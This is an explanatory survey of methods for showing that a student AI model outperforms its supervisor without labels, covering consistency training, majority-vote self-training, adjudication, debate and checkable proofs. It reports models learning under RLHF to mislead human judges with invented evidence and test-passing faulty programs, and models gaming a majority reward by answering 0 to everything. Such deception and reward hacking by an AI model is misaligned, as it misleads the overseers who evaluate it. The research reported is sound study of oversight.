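The blog task shows most clearly that labels can pass a consistency check and still be wrong. The task is to identify which of two posts was written by a man, given that a woman wrote the other. Wen and colleagues chose it because language models are far better at it than people. They hired five annotators to label 48 pairs for training and 100 for testing. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, but only 53.8% were correct on the training pairs and 60% on the test pairs. ICM reached about 80%.

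For this task, consistency means that the answer must not depend on which post comes first. A person who tosses a coin once for each pair and keeps the result satisfies this rule. The annotators also satisfied it, and ICM repairs any violations as it runs. Counting violations therefore cannot rank the annotators and ICM, although their accuracies differ by 20 percentage points. Both sets of answers are admissible under the admissible-key test, so the test leaves their ranking undecided.

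Comparing the answers with each other would not help either, because a disagreement rate limits the size of the gap but not its direction.

The results on this task are also good evidence for training without a supervisor. Giving the same model the annotators' labels as examples did not bring out its full ability, while ICM almost matched training on correct answers, so insisting on human labels here would have produced a worse model.

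Wen and colleagues then built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one does. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

Nobody could have guessed this preference, so the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability. But the poem task has the same kind of consistency rule as the blog task, and a judge with any settled taste in poetry satisfies it. So checking the rule can't reveal that the labels reflect a different preference from the intended one.

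### Stress tests with labels held back

Real tasks may be harder than the benchmarks on which these methods succeed. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note that in many benchmarks truth is the most prominent feature, true and false claims are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties.

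They tested CCS, PCA and a substitute for ICM that uses less compute. In this substitute, a model repeatedly relabels examples, guided by its own previous labels. They also trained probes on labels for an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, hoping the probes would transfer to harder tasks.

**Distracting features.** The first test used pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. The researchers also asked which statements in a set of political statements were factually correct. Almost every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

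In the second test, methods had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe, as it might be in practice. Only the probe trained on labelled number comparisons, which does not use the unbalanced data, scored above 0.75 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter model. Imbalance did not always hurt, since CCS and PCA did at least as well on maths when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were.

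The third test mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, which have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the value judgments. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths, where 50% means that a method was about equally confident on both. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but the maths share did not reach 60% for any of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods.

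Combining several methods helped in some cases but did not reliably solve any of the three problems. The researchers acknowledge that some of the mixtures are artificial, and a real dataset may contain weaker distractions. They worry most that developers would use such methods where they have no labels and so would not notice the failures, for example to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss.

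### Coherence as a form of regularization

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theoretical explanation of why methods like ICM often work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set, adding one answer at a time:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

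This number is negative, and its magnitude is the number of bits needed to describe the answers using the model. Coherent answers therefore follow patterns that are simple for the model to encode. Favouring simple patterns is a form of regularization, a standard way to keep a learner from fitting chance features of a small labelled sample.

One of the paper's theorems makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of a set of answers on *N* randomly chosen labelled questions differs from its accuracy on all questions by at most

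$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For answers that take 100 bits to describe, 1,000 labels determine the accuracy to within 32 percentage points with 95% probability, and 10,000 labels determine it to within 10. Another theorem compares models used to measure simplicity. The model closest to the process that generated the data gives the best lower bound on accuracy in the worst case, and a pretrained language model is the natural candidate.

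Qiu and colleagues warn that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best in practice, and they did not compare coherence with other kinds of regularization. The bound's dependence on *N* is a more serious limit for a comparison without labels, because the bound widens as labels become scarcer and does not exist without any. The researchers conjecture that maximising coherence alone can achieve the same result when the model has already trained on similar labelled examples, but their only support is a heuristic argument.

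Maximising coherence raises the chance that the whole set of answers is right, but even with a perfect model of the data, it may not minimise the number of errors. In an example adapted from the paper, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The rest put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on chips, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. The most coherent guess about a stranger is mayonnaise on both, which is completely right 30% of the time. But that guess averages 0.6 correct answers out of two, while guessing mustard and ketchup averages 0.7.

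The paper's experiments suggest that coherence carries information a weak supervisor would otherwise miss. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, and used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, as the judge. When Qwen scored each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities, but a measure of how well the solutions in a group predicted one another ranked the honest ones higher.

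In another experiment, Llama 3.2 1B repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems while able to see its other answers. Average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. That round came about halfway through, but identifying it requires labels.

### Training on the majority answer

Majority voting provides an even simpler consistency reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. They then updated the model and repeated the process with new problems.

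A small example shows why this can work at first. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on each of eight problems. On each of two others, it is right 30% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its majority answer, accuracy rises to 80%. The model now always answers the first eight problems correctly, though it has learned nothing new about them, and it never answers the other two correctly.

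Shafayat and colleagues found large gains of this kind. The model's peak accuracy on separate competition problems was about double its accuracy before training. With two of the three training sets, the model essentially matched the best result from training on correct answers. With the third and hardest set, DAPO, it reached 75% of the final performance from training on correct answers.

Accuracy on DAPO peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as the majority reward jumped. Training on correct answers kept improving accuracy. The researchers read the model's responses and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the majority reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Longer training on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse.

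They found several ways to prevent or delay it:

- **Stopping early.** A labelled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find a stopping point close to the peak.
- **Fixing the majority answers in advance.** Taking them from the original model, instead of updating them during training, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy.
- **Choosing easier problems.** Training only on the third of problems with the strongest initial majorities delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of training on correct answers for the full set.

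The last two remedies need no labels during training. But the researchers needed labels to learn that they worked, and a developer on a new task would have to assume that they work there too.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, give an extreme example. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority reward, and accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846 the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question and earned the full reward. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sugar in its reasoning, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another response it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

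Training had turned these into self-consistent errors, which repetition cannot expose. They also show that consistency, ability and accuracy do not always go together, since the model worked out the right answers but gave wrong ones with perfect consistency.

Of the models that Rahman and colleagues tested, only those with extra mathematical pretraining improved steadily under the majority reward. A Llama model that had failed began to improve after the researchers first trained it on written-out reasoning, but this fix also relied on labels, because they used only reasoning that led to correct final answers.

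### Why more exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

A natural remedy is to reward a model for exploring, so that it keeps producing a range of answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analysed how strong such a reward must be. They also proved a limit on what it can achieve. If the training treats all answers to a question alike, apart from how often the model gives them, it preserves the order of their probabilities.

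One answer can never overtake another, because the two would first have to become equally probable, and training would then, by symmetry, change both probabilities by the same amount and keep them equal. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, exploration might narrow the gap to 52% and 48%, but the wrong answer would stay ahead.

Hwang and Hwang tested exploration with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 maths problems. They used labels to choose problems on which half of the model's initial majority answers were wrong, so the results do not represent typical problems. After 200 steps without exploration, the model gave one answer at least 95% of the time on roughly 70% of the problems they checked for collapse. A bonus for rare answers cut this to under 2%. The table shows how it affected accuracy:

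| | Untrained | Majority reward | With bonus for rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 answers is right | not given | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate grading model picks a right answer from 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more right answers available but lost most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Exploration is therefore useful mainly if something else can identify the right answer. With the grading model Hwang and Hwang used, the untrained model did best.

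The proof covers the average effect of training on one question at a time. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can change how it ranks the answers to another. In the researchers' multiple-choice experiments, the leading answer sometimes changed after a collapse. The reward does not make such a change more likely to favour the right answer. Reliably correcting wrong majorities requires information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a verifier's rejection of some answers.

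### When a check becomes the training goal

The blog experiment shows that training for consistency can bring out abilities in a model that its human supervisors lack. The failures don't show that such training is useless, or that a student trained this way is no better than its supervisor. But in each study, researchers needed labels to find out whether accuracy had improved. Without them, a developer could mistake the model that answered 0 to everything for the most successful one, since it had a perfect reward.

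Training on a check also makes passing it weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a model always gives the same answer when asked repeatedly on 80% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. Repetition then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four. If training makes the model repeat itself on every question, repetition no longer changes the odds. This can happen even if the training also improves accuracy.

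Developers can preserve some evidence of a model's errors by keeping certain consistency checks out of training. ArbitrageForecaster became more consistent on the checks it used to repair its forecasts but did not reliably improve on others, so the unused checks could still expose its errors.

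## Mistakes and proofs that the supervisor can check

A consistency violation shows that one of several answers is wrong, but not which one. A supervisor learns more when someone points to a particular mistake that it can confirm. Suppose the supervisor has approved a program that sorts lists, and the student objects that the program loses repeated entries. Finding the bug may have taken hours, but the supervisor can confirm it in seconds by entering 3, 1, 3 and getting back 1, 3.

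The supervisor may recognise a mistake in the student's answer, or recognise and concede its own. When they disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, so confirming that one made a mistake shows that the other was right. *Adjudication* means re-examining disputed questions to settle who is right, and adjudicating enough of them can certify that the student is better.

### How many disputes to settle

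Suppose a student and its supervisor answer 1,000 yes/no questions and disagree on 120. Adjudication settles 50 disputes for the student and 20 for the supervisor, and 50 stay open. The other 880 questions cannot affect the ranking. If the student has *a* settled wins, the supervisor has *b* and *u* disputes are open, then

$$a-b-u \;\leq\; \text{student's lead in correct answers} \;\leq\; a-b+u$$

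The student's lead is therefore between −20 and +80 answers, or −2 and +8 percentage points. Before adjudication, the disagreement rate limited it only to between −12 and +12 percentage points.

Once the student's net wins outnumber the open disputes, the lower limit is above zero and the student is certified on these 1,000 questions. Since *a*, *b* and *u* add up to all 120 disputes, this happens when the student has won more than half of them. It needs 61 wins, 11 more than it has, and the other 39 open disputes don't have to be settled.

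Catching the supervisor in a mistake rules out a win for the supervisor in that dispute. It does not prove the student right if the question has more than two possible answers, because both may be wrong. If the supervisor admitted it was wrong in all 50 open disputes, the student's lead would be at least 30, even if nobody knew the correct answers.

The bounds assume that every settlement is correct. Each dispute wrongly settled for the student inflates the student's lead by two, because it adds a win for the student and removes one from the supervisor. If all 120 disputes were settled and the student appeared to win by 75 to 45, then 15 such errors would mean that the two were really tied.

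The bounds also allow for the student losing every open dispute, because the settled disputes may be the easy ones, and a student could win most of those and lose most of the rest. Random sampling removes this problem. If an observer drew 70 of the 120 disputes at random, settled every one and got the same result of 50 to 20, the student would almost certainly be ahead. A student that was right in at most half of the 120 disputes would get a result this good in fewer than one in 1,000 samples.

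### Experts re-judge disputed reference answers

Benchmarks provide real examples, because their reference answers are sometimes less accurate than the models being tested. MedCalc-Bench asks models to compute medical risk scores from patient notes, and its creators used GPT-4 to help produce the reference answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recompute the 1,047 test answers without seeing the originals. The copies agreed closely enough to give new answers to 887 questions, and 286 of these conflicted with the originals.

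Three physicians then recomputed 50 of the cases with the largest conflicts, usually without seeing either answer. Their answers matched the new answers in 37 cases and the original answers in 10.

This is strong evidence about those 50 cases, but it does not certify the new answers on the whole test. The new answers have 27 net wins, and 236 conflicts are still open, so their lead on the 887 questions could be anywhere from −209 to +263. The 37-to-10 result may not hold for smaller conflicts, because Ye and colleagues chose large ones to make the best use of the physicians' time. Only one physician judged each case, so the study also can't show how often physicians would disagree.

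Wrong reference answers can make a good model look bad. When Ye and colleagues graded leading models against the original answers instead of the new ones, the models' accuracy was 16 to 23 percentage points lower.

Other studies choose their disputes differently. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) describes a random sample of 20 conflicts between an AI system and non-expert staff for each of eight facts about stroke patients. A random sample supports conclusions about all the conflicts, but 20 is too few for a precise estimate. If experts sided with the AI system in 14 of 20, its true share of wins could still be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. For *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), senior doctors saw both diagnoses and re-judged the 20 cases in which AI models and an earlier panel of doctors disagreed most. This design is better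 for finding what each side misses than for estimating which side is usually right.

The result can also depend on who judges. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's objections mattered, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which specialist's judgments were used as the reference.

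*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured how much AI output helped people label medical images. When decisions were scored against the original reference labels, AI output changed 184 from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong, a gain of 4.9 percentage points. When they were scored against an independent standard set by radiologists, and only on the 27 images the radiologists found unambiguous, AI output helped in 61 cases and did harm in 40, a gain of 1.5 points.

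AI judges can miss errors that people see. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), AI judges missed almost all the labelling errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a benchmark of difficult photographs.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

Some disputes stay open because the supervisor never notices a flaw, so researchers have tested whether a model can point it out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of long texts. The writers of some summaries had planted a flaw that was hard to detect and recorded what it was. People who saw eight model-written critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people who worked alone.

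The researchers needed planted flaws to tell whether the critiques exposed more real mistakes or just persuaded people to accept more bad objections. The writers also judged the objections people submitted, and considered 71% valid when people had the model's help and 73% when they didn't. The model therefore increased the number of objections without making them noticeably less likely to be valid.

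The models could often detect that an answer was flawed but not explain the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A student may therefore detect that its supervisor is wrong but be unable to show it.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic based on GPT-4 to review code into which paid reviewers had inserted subtle bugs. The critic caught substantially more of these bugs than other reviewers from the same pool, who took a median of about 50 minutes per example, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

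The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated "flawless". When the critic objected, a second person who read the objection substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique. These lower ratings are concessions by the supervisor's side, since the human ratings were part of the training signal. But the two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers to which the critic objected.

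### Finding the real flaw

A judge can correctly reject a solution for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with worked solutions in which experts had identified the errors. Models and human experts decided whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what the flaw was. The table gives the best model's score and the human score on three of the tasks. Verdicts are scored by F1, which combines the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The score for naming the flaw is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge identified the real error.

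| Task | Verdict: model | Verdict: human | Naming the flaw: model | Naming the flaw: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| The same, but only arguments with a right conclusion and wrong reasons | not scored | not scored | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The human scores for the medical questions come from a single clinician, and a group might have done better. Flaws were hardest to find in arguments that reached the right conclusion. But the experts often disagreed about these arguments too, so some of them may be ambiguous.

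Arguments that reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning are a problem for adjudication because superiority depends only on the answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 written chains of reasoning and found 24 with a correct answer and a genuine error in the reasoning. A supervisor that settles disputes by looking for such errors could rule against the side with the right answer. Errors in reasoning are also harder to agree on. A physicist and a group of debating language models agreed on whether the answer was right in 95.6% of cases, but on whether the reasoning contained an error in only 79.3%.

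Some errors are impractical to find even when both sides know they exist. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a dishonest argument with many steps, exactly one of which is false, and finding that step would require factoring a very large number. An honest opponent therefore cannot show the supervisor which step is false.

A student may also be right for reasons it cannot put into words. In a longer 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model that must convince a judge which word is most likely to come next in a document. The model's best guess may rest on thousands of statistical patterns, while a worse guess has a simple argument for it. If the judge rewards good arguments, the model may do better by giving the worse guess. Adjudication would then understate how accurate the student could be.

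### False concessions

A student can also win disputes that it should lose. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People judged the models' answers from before and after this training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They could consult the passages and run the programs on their own tests. The table shows how often the judges approved wrong answers.

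| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted approval by human judges of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Rewarding approval barely improved the models' accuracy. Their wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence and fewer obvious contradictions, and their faulty programs more often passed the few tests that the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that rewarding approval had made them misleading. The models were small by current standards and the judges had little time, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

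Errors at these rates can reverse a ranking. Suppose the student is right in only 20 of 120 disputes, and the supervisor accepts 75% of the student's right answers, or 15. If it accepts 41% of the 100 wrong ones, the student wins 56 disputes and the supervisor 64, so the ranking is still correct. If it accepts 65%, the student wins 80 to 40, and adjudication would certify a student that is 80 correct answers behind its supervisor.

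Researchers can plant errors in some of a model's work to measure how often a judge misses errors or flags correct work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and wrongly flagged 10% of its correct assessments.

It also helps to record the supervisor's judgment before the supervisor sees the student's argument. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician and an AI system graded the importance of 24 facts from medical consultations and disagreed on 15. After seeing the system's grades and reasoning, the clinician changed five grades to match and kept ten. The five changes look like real corrections because they rested on context that the clinician had not weighed in a quick first pass. One involved a cough that, together with signs in the patient's calf, suggested a blood clot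 in the lung. But without labels, nobody can be sure that the system didn't just persuade the clinician.

Letting each side answer the other may prevent some false concessions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false claim about a little-known development in science or technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. When the model argued for only one claim, whether true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

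Judges who are right 57.6% of the time are still poor adjudicators. If their mistakes favour neither side, their verdicts shrink any true lead to about 15% of its size. If a student deserved to win 80 of 120 disputes, a lead of 40, the judges would give it a lead of about six on average, and chance could easily reverse that. In a larger group of people who had read debates, verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time. But these made up only 28% of the verdicts, so relying only on them would leave most disputes open.

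AI judges gained less from debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A weak supervising model may therefore become less accurate after hearing both sides.

### A counterexample anyone can check

False concessions are much less likely when the supervisor can check an answer by calculation instead of judging an argument for it. In July 2026 an AI model helped produce such an answer to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics.

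The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed by another polynomial map. Two different inputs could then never give the same output.

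As Monash Lens recounts in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media after working with the company's model Fable 5. The mathematician Terence Tao explains it on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With *p* standing for 1 + *xy*, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

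$$p^3z+y^2p(3p+1),\qquad y+3xp^2z+3xy^2(3p+1),\qquad 2x-3x^2y-x^3z$$

Three different inputs give the output (−1/4, 0, 0):

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

For the second input, *p* is −1/2, so the first number is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Anyone can check the rest by hand in a few minutes.

The supervisor must also confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes a longer but routine calculation. Checking its value at random points is nearly as good. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18, so if it were not always −2, it would equal −2 at no more than 1.8% of points whose three coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The chance that two of these points, chosen at random, would both miss the error is therefore less than one in 3,000.

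Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao notes that a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has 120 coefficients, and that making the determinant constant could involve as many as 1,329 equations. He thinks a brute-force search is highly unlikely to have found a solution.

If a supervisor had answered that the conjecture is true in three dimensions and its student had answered that it is false, the counterexample would prove the student right without a label, even if the student had first proposed a thousand false ones. But the proof certifies the student's answer to this question only. It does not settle even the two-dimensional version of the conjecture, which is still open.

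### Proofs checked by computer

Most mathematical results need proofs long enough that a supervisor could easily miss a mistake. A student can avoid this problem by writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle. A small program called a kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. The supervisor does not have to understand the proof or trust its author.

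*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the map in Isabelle. Other people published Lean versions on the day of Alpöge's announcement.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended question. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formal statement that uses this subtraction may mean something different from the same formula in a textbook, and if it does, a valid proof would not settle the textbook question. Reading a statement is usually far easier than reading its proof, but it requires someone who understands both the formal language and the original question.

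### Using a program's own answers to check it

Some answers have no short proof, but a supervisor can still check them by asking the same program more questions. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced this idea, called *program checking*, in 1989. Their checker tests a program's answer to one particular question and must meet two conditions:

- If the program is right on all questions, the checker accepts the answer with high probability.
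- If the answer is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability, whatever the program does on other questions.

One example concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one produces the other. If a program answers that two graphs are isomorphic, the checker asks the program further questions to work out a relabelling, then confirms directly that it works.

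If the program answers that two graphs are not isomorphic, the checker secretly picks one of them at random and shuffles its labels. It then asks the program whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to the first graph. If the original answer was right, a correct program will answer yes whenever the checker picked the first graph and no whenever it picked the second. If the original answer was wrong, shuffled copies of the two graphs look just alike, so the program can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

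A program that is consistently wrong can pass many of the consistency checks described earlier, but it can't reliably pass this one, because the checker records which graph it shuffled. If the program's original answer is right, the coin toss is a label for the new question. A rejection proves only that the program is wrong somewhere, since the mistake may be in its answer to one of the extra questions.

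### The linearity test

In 1990, Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld extended the approach from single answers to whole functions. Their best-known test applies to *linear* functions, for which *f*(*x* + *y*) always equals *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). Suppose a program takes 100 bits as input and returns one bit, and addition works without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0 in every position. The tester picks two random inputs *x* and *y* and checks whether the program's outputs for *x* and *y* add up to its output for *x* + *y*.

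Mihir Bellare and colleagues later proved that, for such one-bit functions, a program that fails a share δ of all possible tests differs from some linear function on at most a share δ of inputs. A modest number of random tests is enough to estimate δ, even though there are 2<sup>100</sup> inputs.

The guarantee does not identify the linear function. Suppose the program is meant to compute parity, which is 1 if the input contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Parity is linear, but so is a function that returns only the first bit, or one that always returns 0. A program that computes either of these passes every test but is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, because any two different linear functions of this kind disagree on half of them. A perfect score on this test, like a clean record on negation checks, therefore does not show that a program is more accurate than guessing.

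The tester needs to check only the 100 inputs that contain exactly one 1, because a linear function's outputs for these inputs determine it completely. By definition, the parity of each is 1. The program may be wrong on one of these inputs, so the tester doesn't rely on its direct answer. For an input *e*, the tester picks a random input *r* and adds the program's outputs for *e* + *r* and *r*. It repeats this with many random choices of *r* and takes the majority result. If the results for all 100 inputs are 1, the linear function close to the program is parity, and δ is an upper limit on the program's error rate.

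The test also gives a lower limit on the error rate. A linearity test can fail only if at least one of the program's three outputs is wrong, so the share of failed tests is at most three times the error rate. A supervisor that fails 30% of tests is therefore wrong on at least 10% of inputs. A student that fails 5% of tests and gives the right results for the 100 special inputs is wrong on at most 5%. This certifies the student as better, with a probability that depends on how many tests the observer runs, and requires no labels beyond what the definition of parity provides.

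Parity is easy to compute directly, so nobody needs this certificate in practice. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld applied the same approach to more demanding calculations, such as multiplying large numbers and matrices. The method depends on a known mathematical structure, and no comparable rule connects most questions in history or medicine.

### Which questions admit a proof

Whether a student can prove its answer depends on the question, and often on which answer is right:

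| Question | Proof of yes | Proof of no |
|---|---|---|
| Do any two inputs to this map give the same output? | Two such inputs | A general argument, possibly long |
| Does this program ever crash? | An input that crashes it | A formal proof about the program |
| Can all these logical conditions hold at once? | One assignment that satisfies them | Often a very long proof |
| Will women hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035? | None before 2035 | None before 2035 |
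| Is this poem better than that one? | None | None |

A proof that the answer to any of the first three questions is yes can be short because one example is enough, but proving a no requires ruling out every possible example. A student can therefore repeatedly prove a supervisor wrong if the supervisor tends to overlook examples. If the supervisor instead tends to see problems that don't exist, the student may be right just as often but find it much harder to prove.

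Answers to questions about the world can rarely be proved completely, but a supervisor can check parts of some of them. For example, a student can point to a test result in a patient's notes that contradicts the supervisor's diagnosis, or show that a quotation does not appear in the cited document. Such evidence may prove the supervisor wrong without proving the student right, but it still narrows the bounds on the student's lead.

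Proofs remove the risk of false concessions, but the disputed questions may still be unrepresentative. A student that proves its supervisor wrong on 61 of 120 disputed yes/no questions in mathematics is certain to be better on that set of questions. However many theorems it proves, they cannot establish whether it is also better at forecasting without an assumption that being better at mathematics goes with being better at forecasting.

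## Ranking models by how well their answers predict one another

Few answers in history or medicine come with a proof that a supervisor can check, so showing that a student is better at such questions requires other evidence. *Peer prediction* gets this evidence from other models' answers. It scores answers by how well they predict one another across models, whereas Internal Coherence Maximization does so within a single model. Researchers in mechanism design, the study of rules that reward honesty, developed peer prediction for surveys and reviews that nobody can verify. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to train and rank language models.

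The admissible-key test shows that answers to unconnected questions cannot determine which of two models is better. Any ranking that peer prediction produces therefore depends on assumptions about the models.

### A question from the 1982 SAT

A circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3 rotates 4 times, because its centre travels around a circle of radius 4. The obvious but wrong answer is 3, the ratio of the two circumferences. The person who set this question for the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance exam, got it wrong.

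In a talk about their method, Qiu and colleagues used this question to show how someone who cannot do the maths might still pick the better of two answers. Alice and Bob each answer the question and guess what the other will say. Alice answers 4 and guesses that Bob will say 3, because she can see why 3 is tempting. Bob answers 3 and guesses that Alice will too. Only Alice guessed correctly, so she wins under the rule. The idea is that people with more information can simulate people with less, but not the reverse.

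The same rule can pick the wrong person. Someone who believes the Moon landings were faked usually knows other people disagree, while a stranger would not guess that belief. The rule works only if an unusual answer comes from extra information. Qiu and colleagues assume honesty, shared initial beliefs and ideal reasoning from those beliefs.

### How the score works

If Alice and Bob earned rewards for predicting each other and for being hard to predict, they could cheat by answering at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore dropped the separate guesses and adapted a mechanism with three roles from Schoenebeck and Yu's *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*. The *source* is the model being scored, the *target* is another model that answered the same question, and the *expert* is a model that tries to predict the target's answer. The expert can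 be much weaker than the other two.

The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer, reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again. The source earns

$$\log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer})$$

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. The models take turns in the roles, and each model's final score is its average score as a source. The answers are usually written solutions of 300 to 1,000 words. The expert also sees both models' answers to three earlier questions, which show how each model tends to respond.

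Dropping the guesses loses part of what made the SAT example work. Suppose three models answer that question with only a number, and two answer 3 while one answers 4. The expert assigns an 80% chance to any model answering 3, which rises to 85% after it sees another model answer 3 and falls to 60% after it sees one answer 4. The model that answered 4 scores 2 log(0.6/0.8), or −0.58, and each of the others scores log(0.85/0.8) + log(0.15/0.2), or −0.23, so the correct answer gets the lowest score. A full written solution might do better, since an explanation of why 3 is tempting would help the expert predict the other models' mistake.

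### What the incentive theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a greater expected reward. The theorem assumes a *common prior*, which means that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Under this assumption, a source's expected reward equals the *mutual information* between its answer and the target's, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Distorting an answer cannot increase its mutual information with anything.

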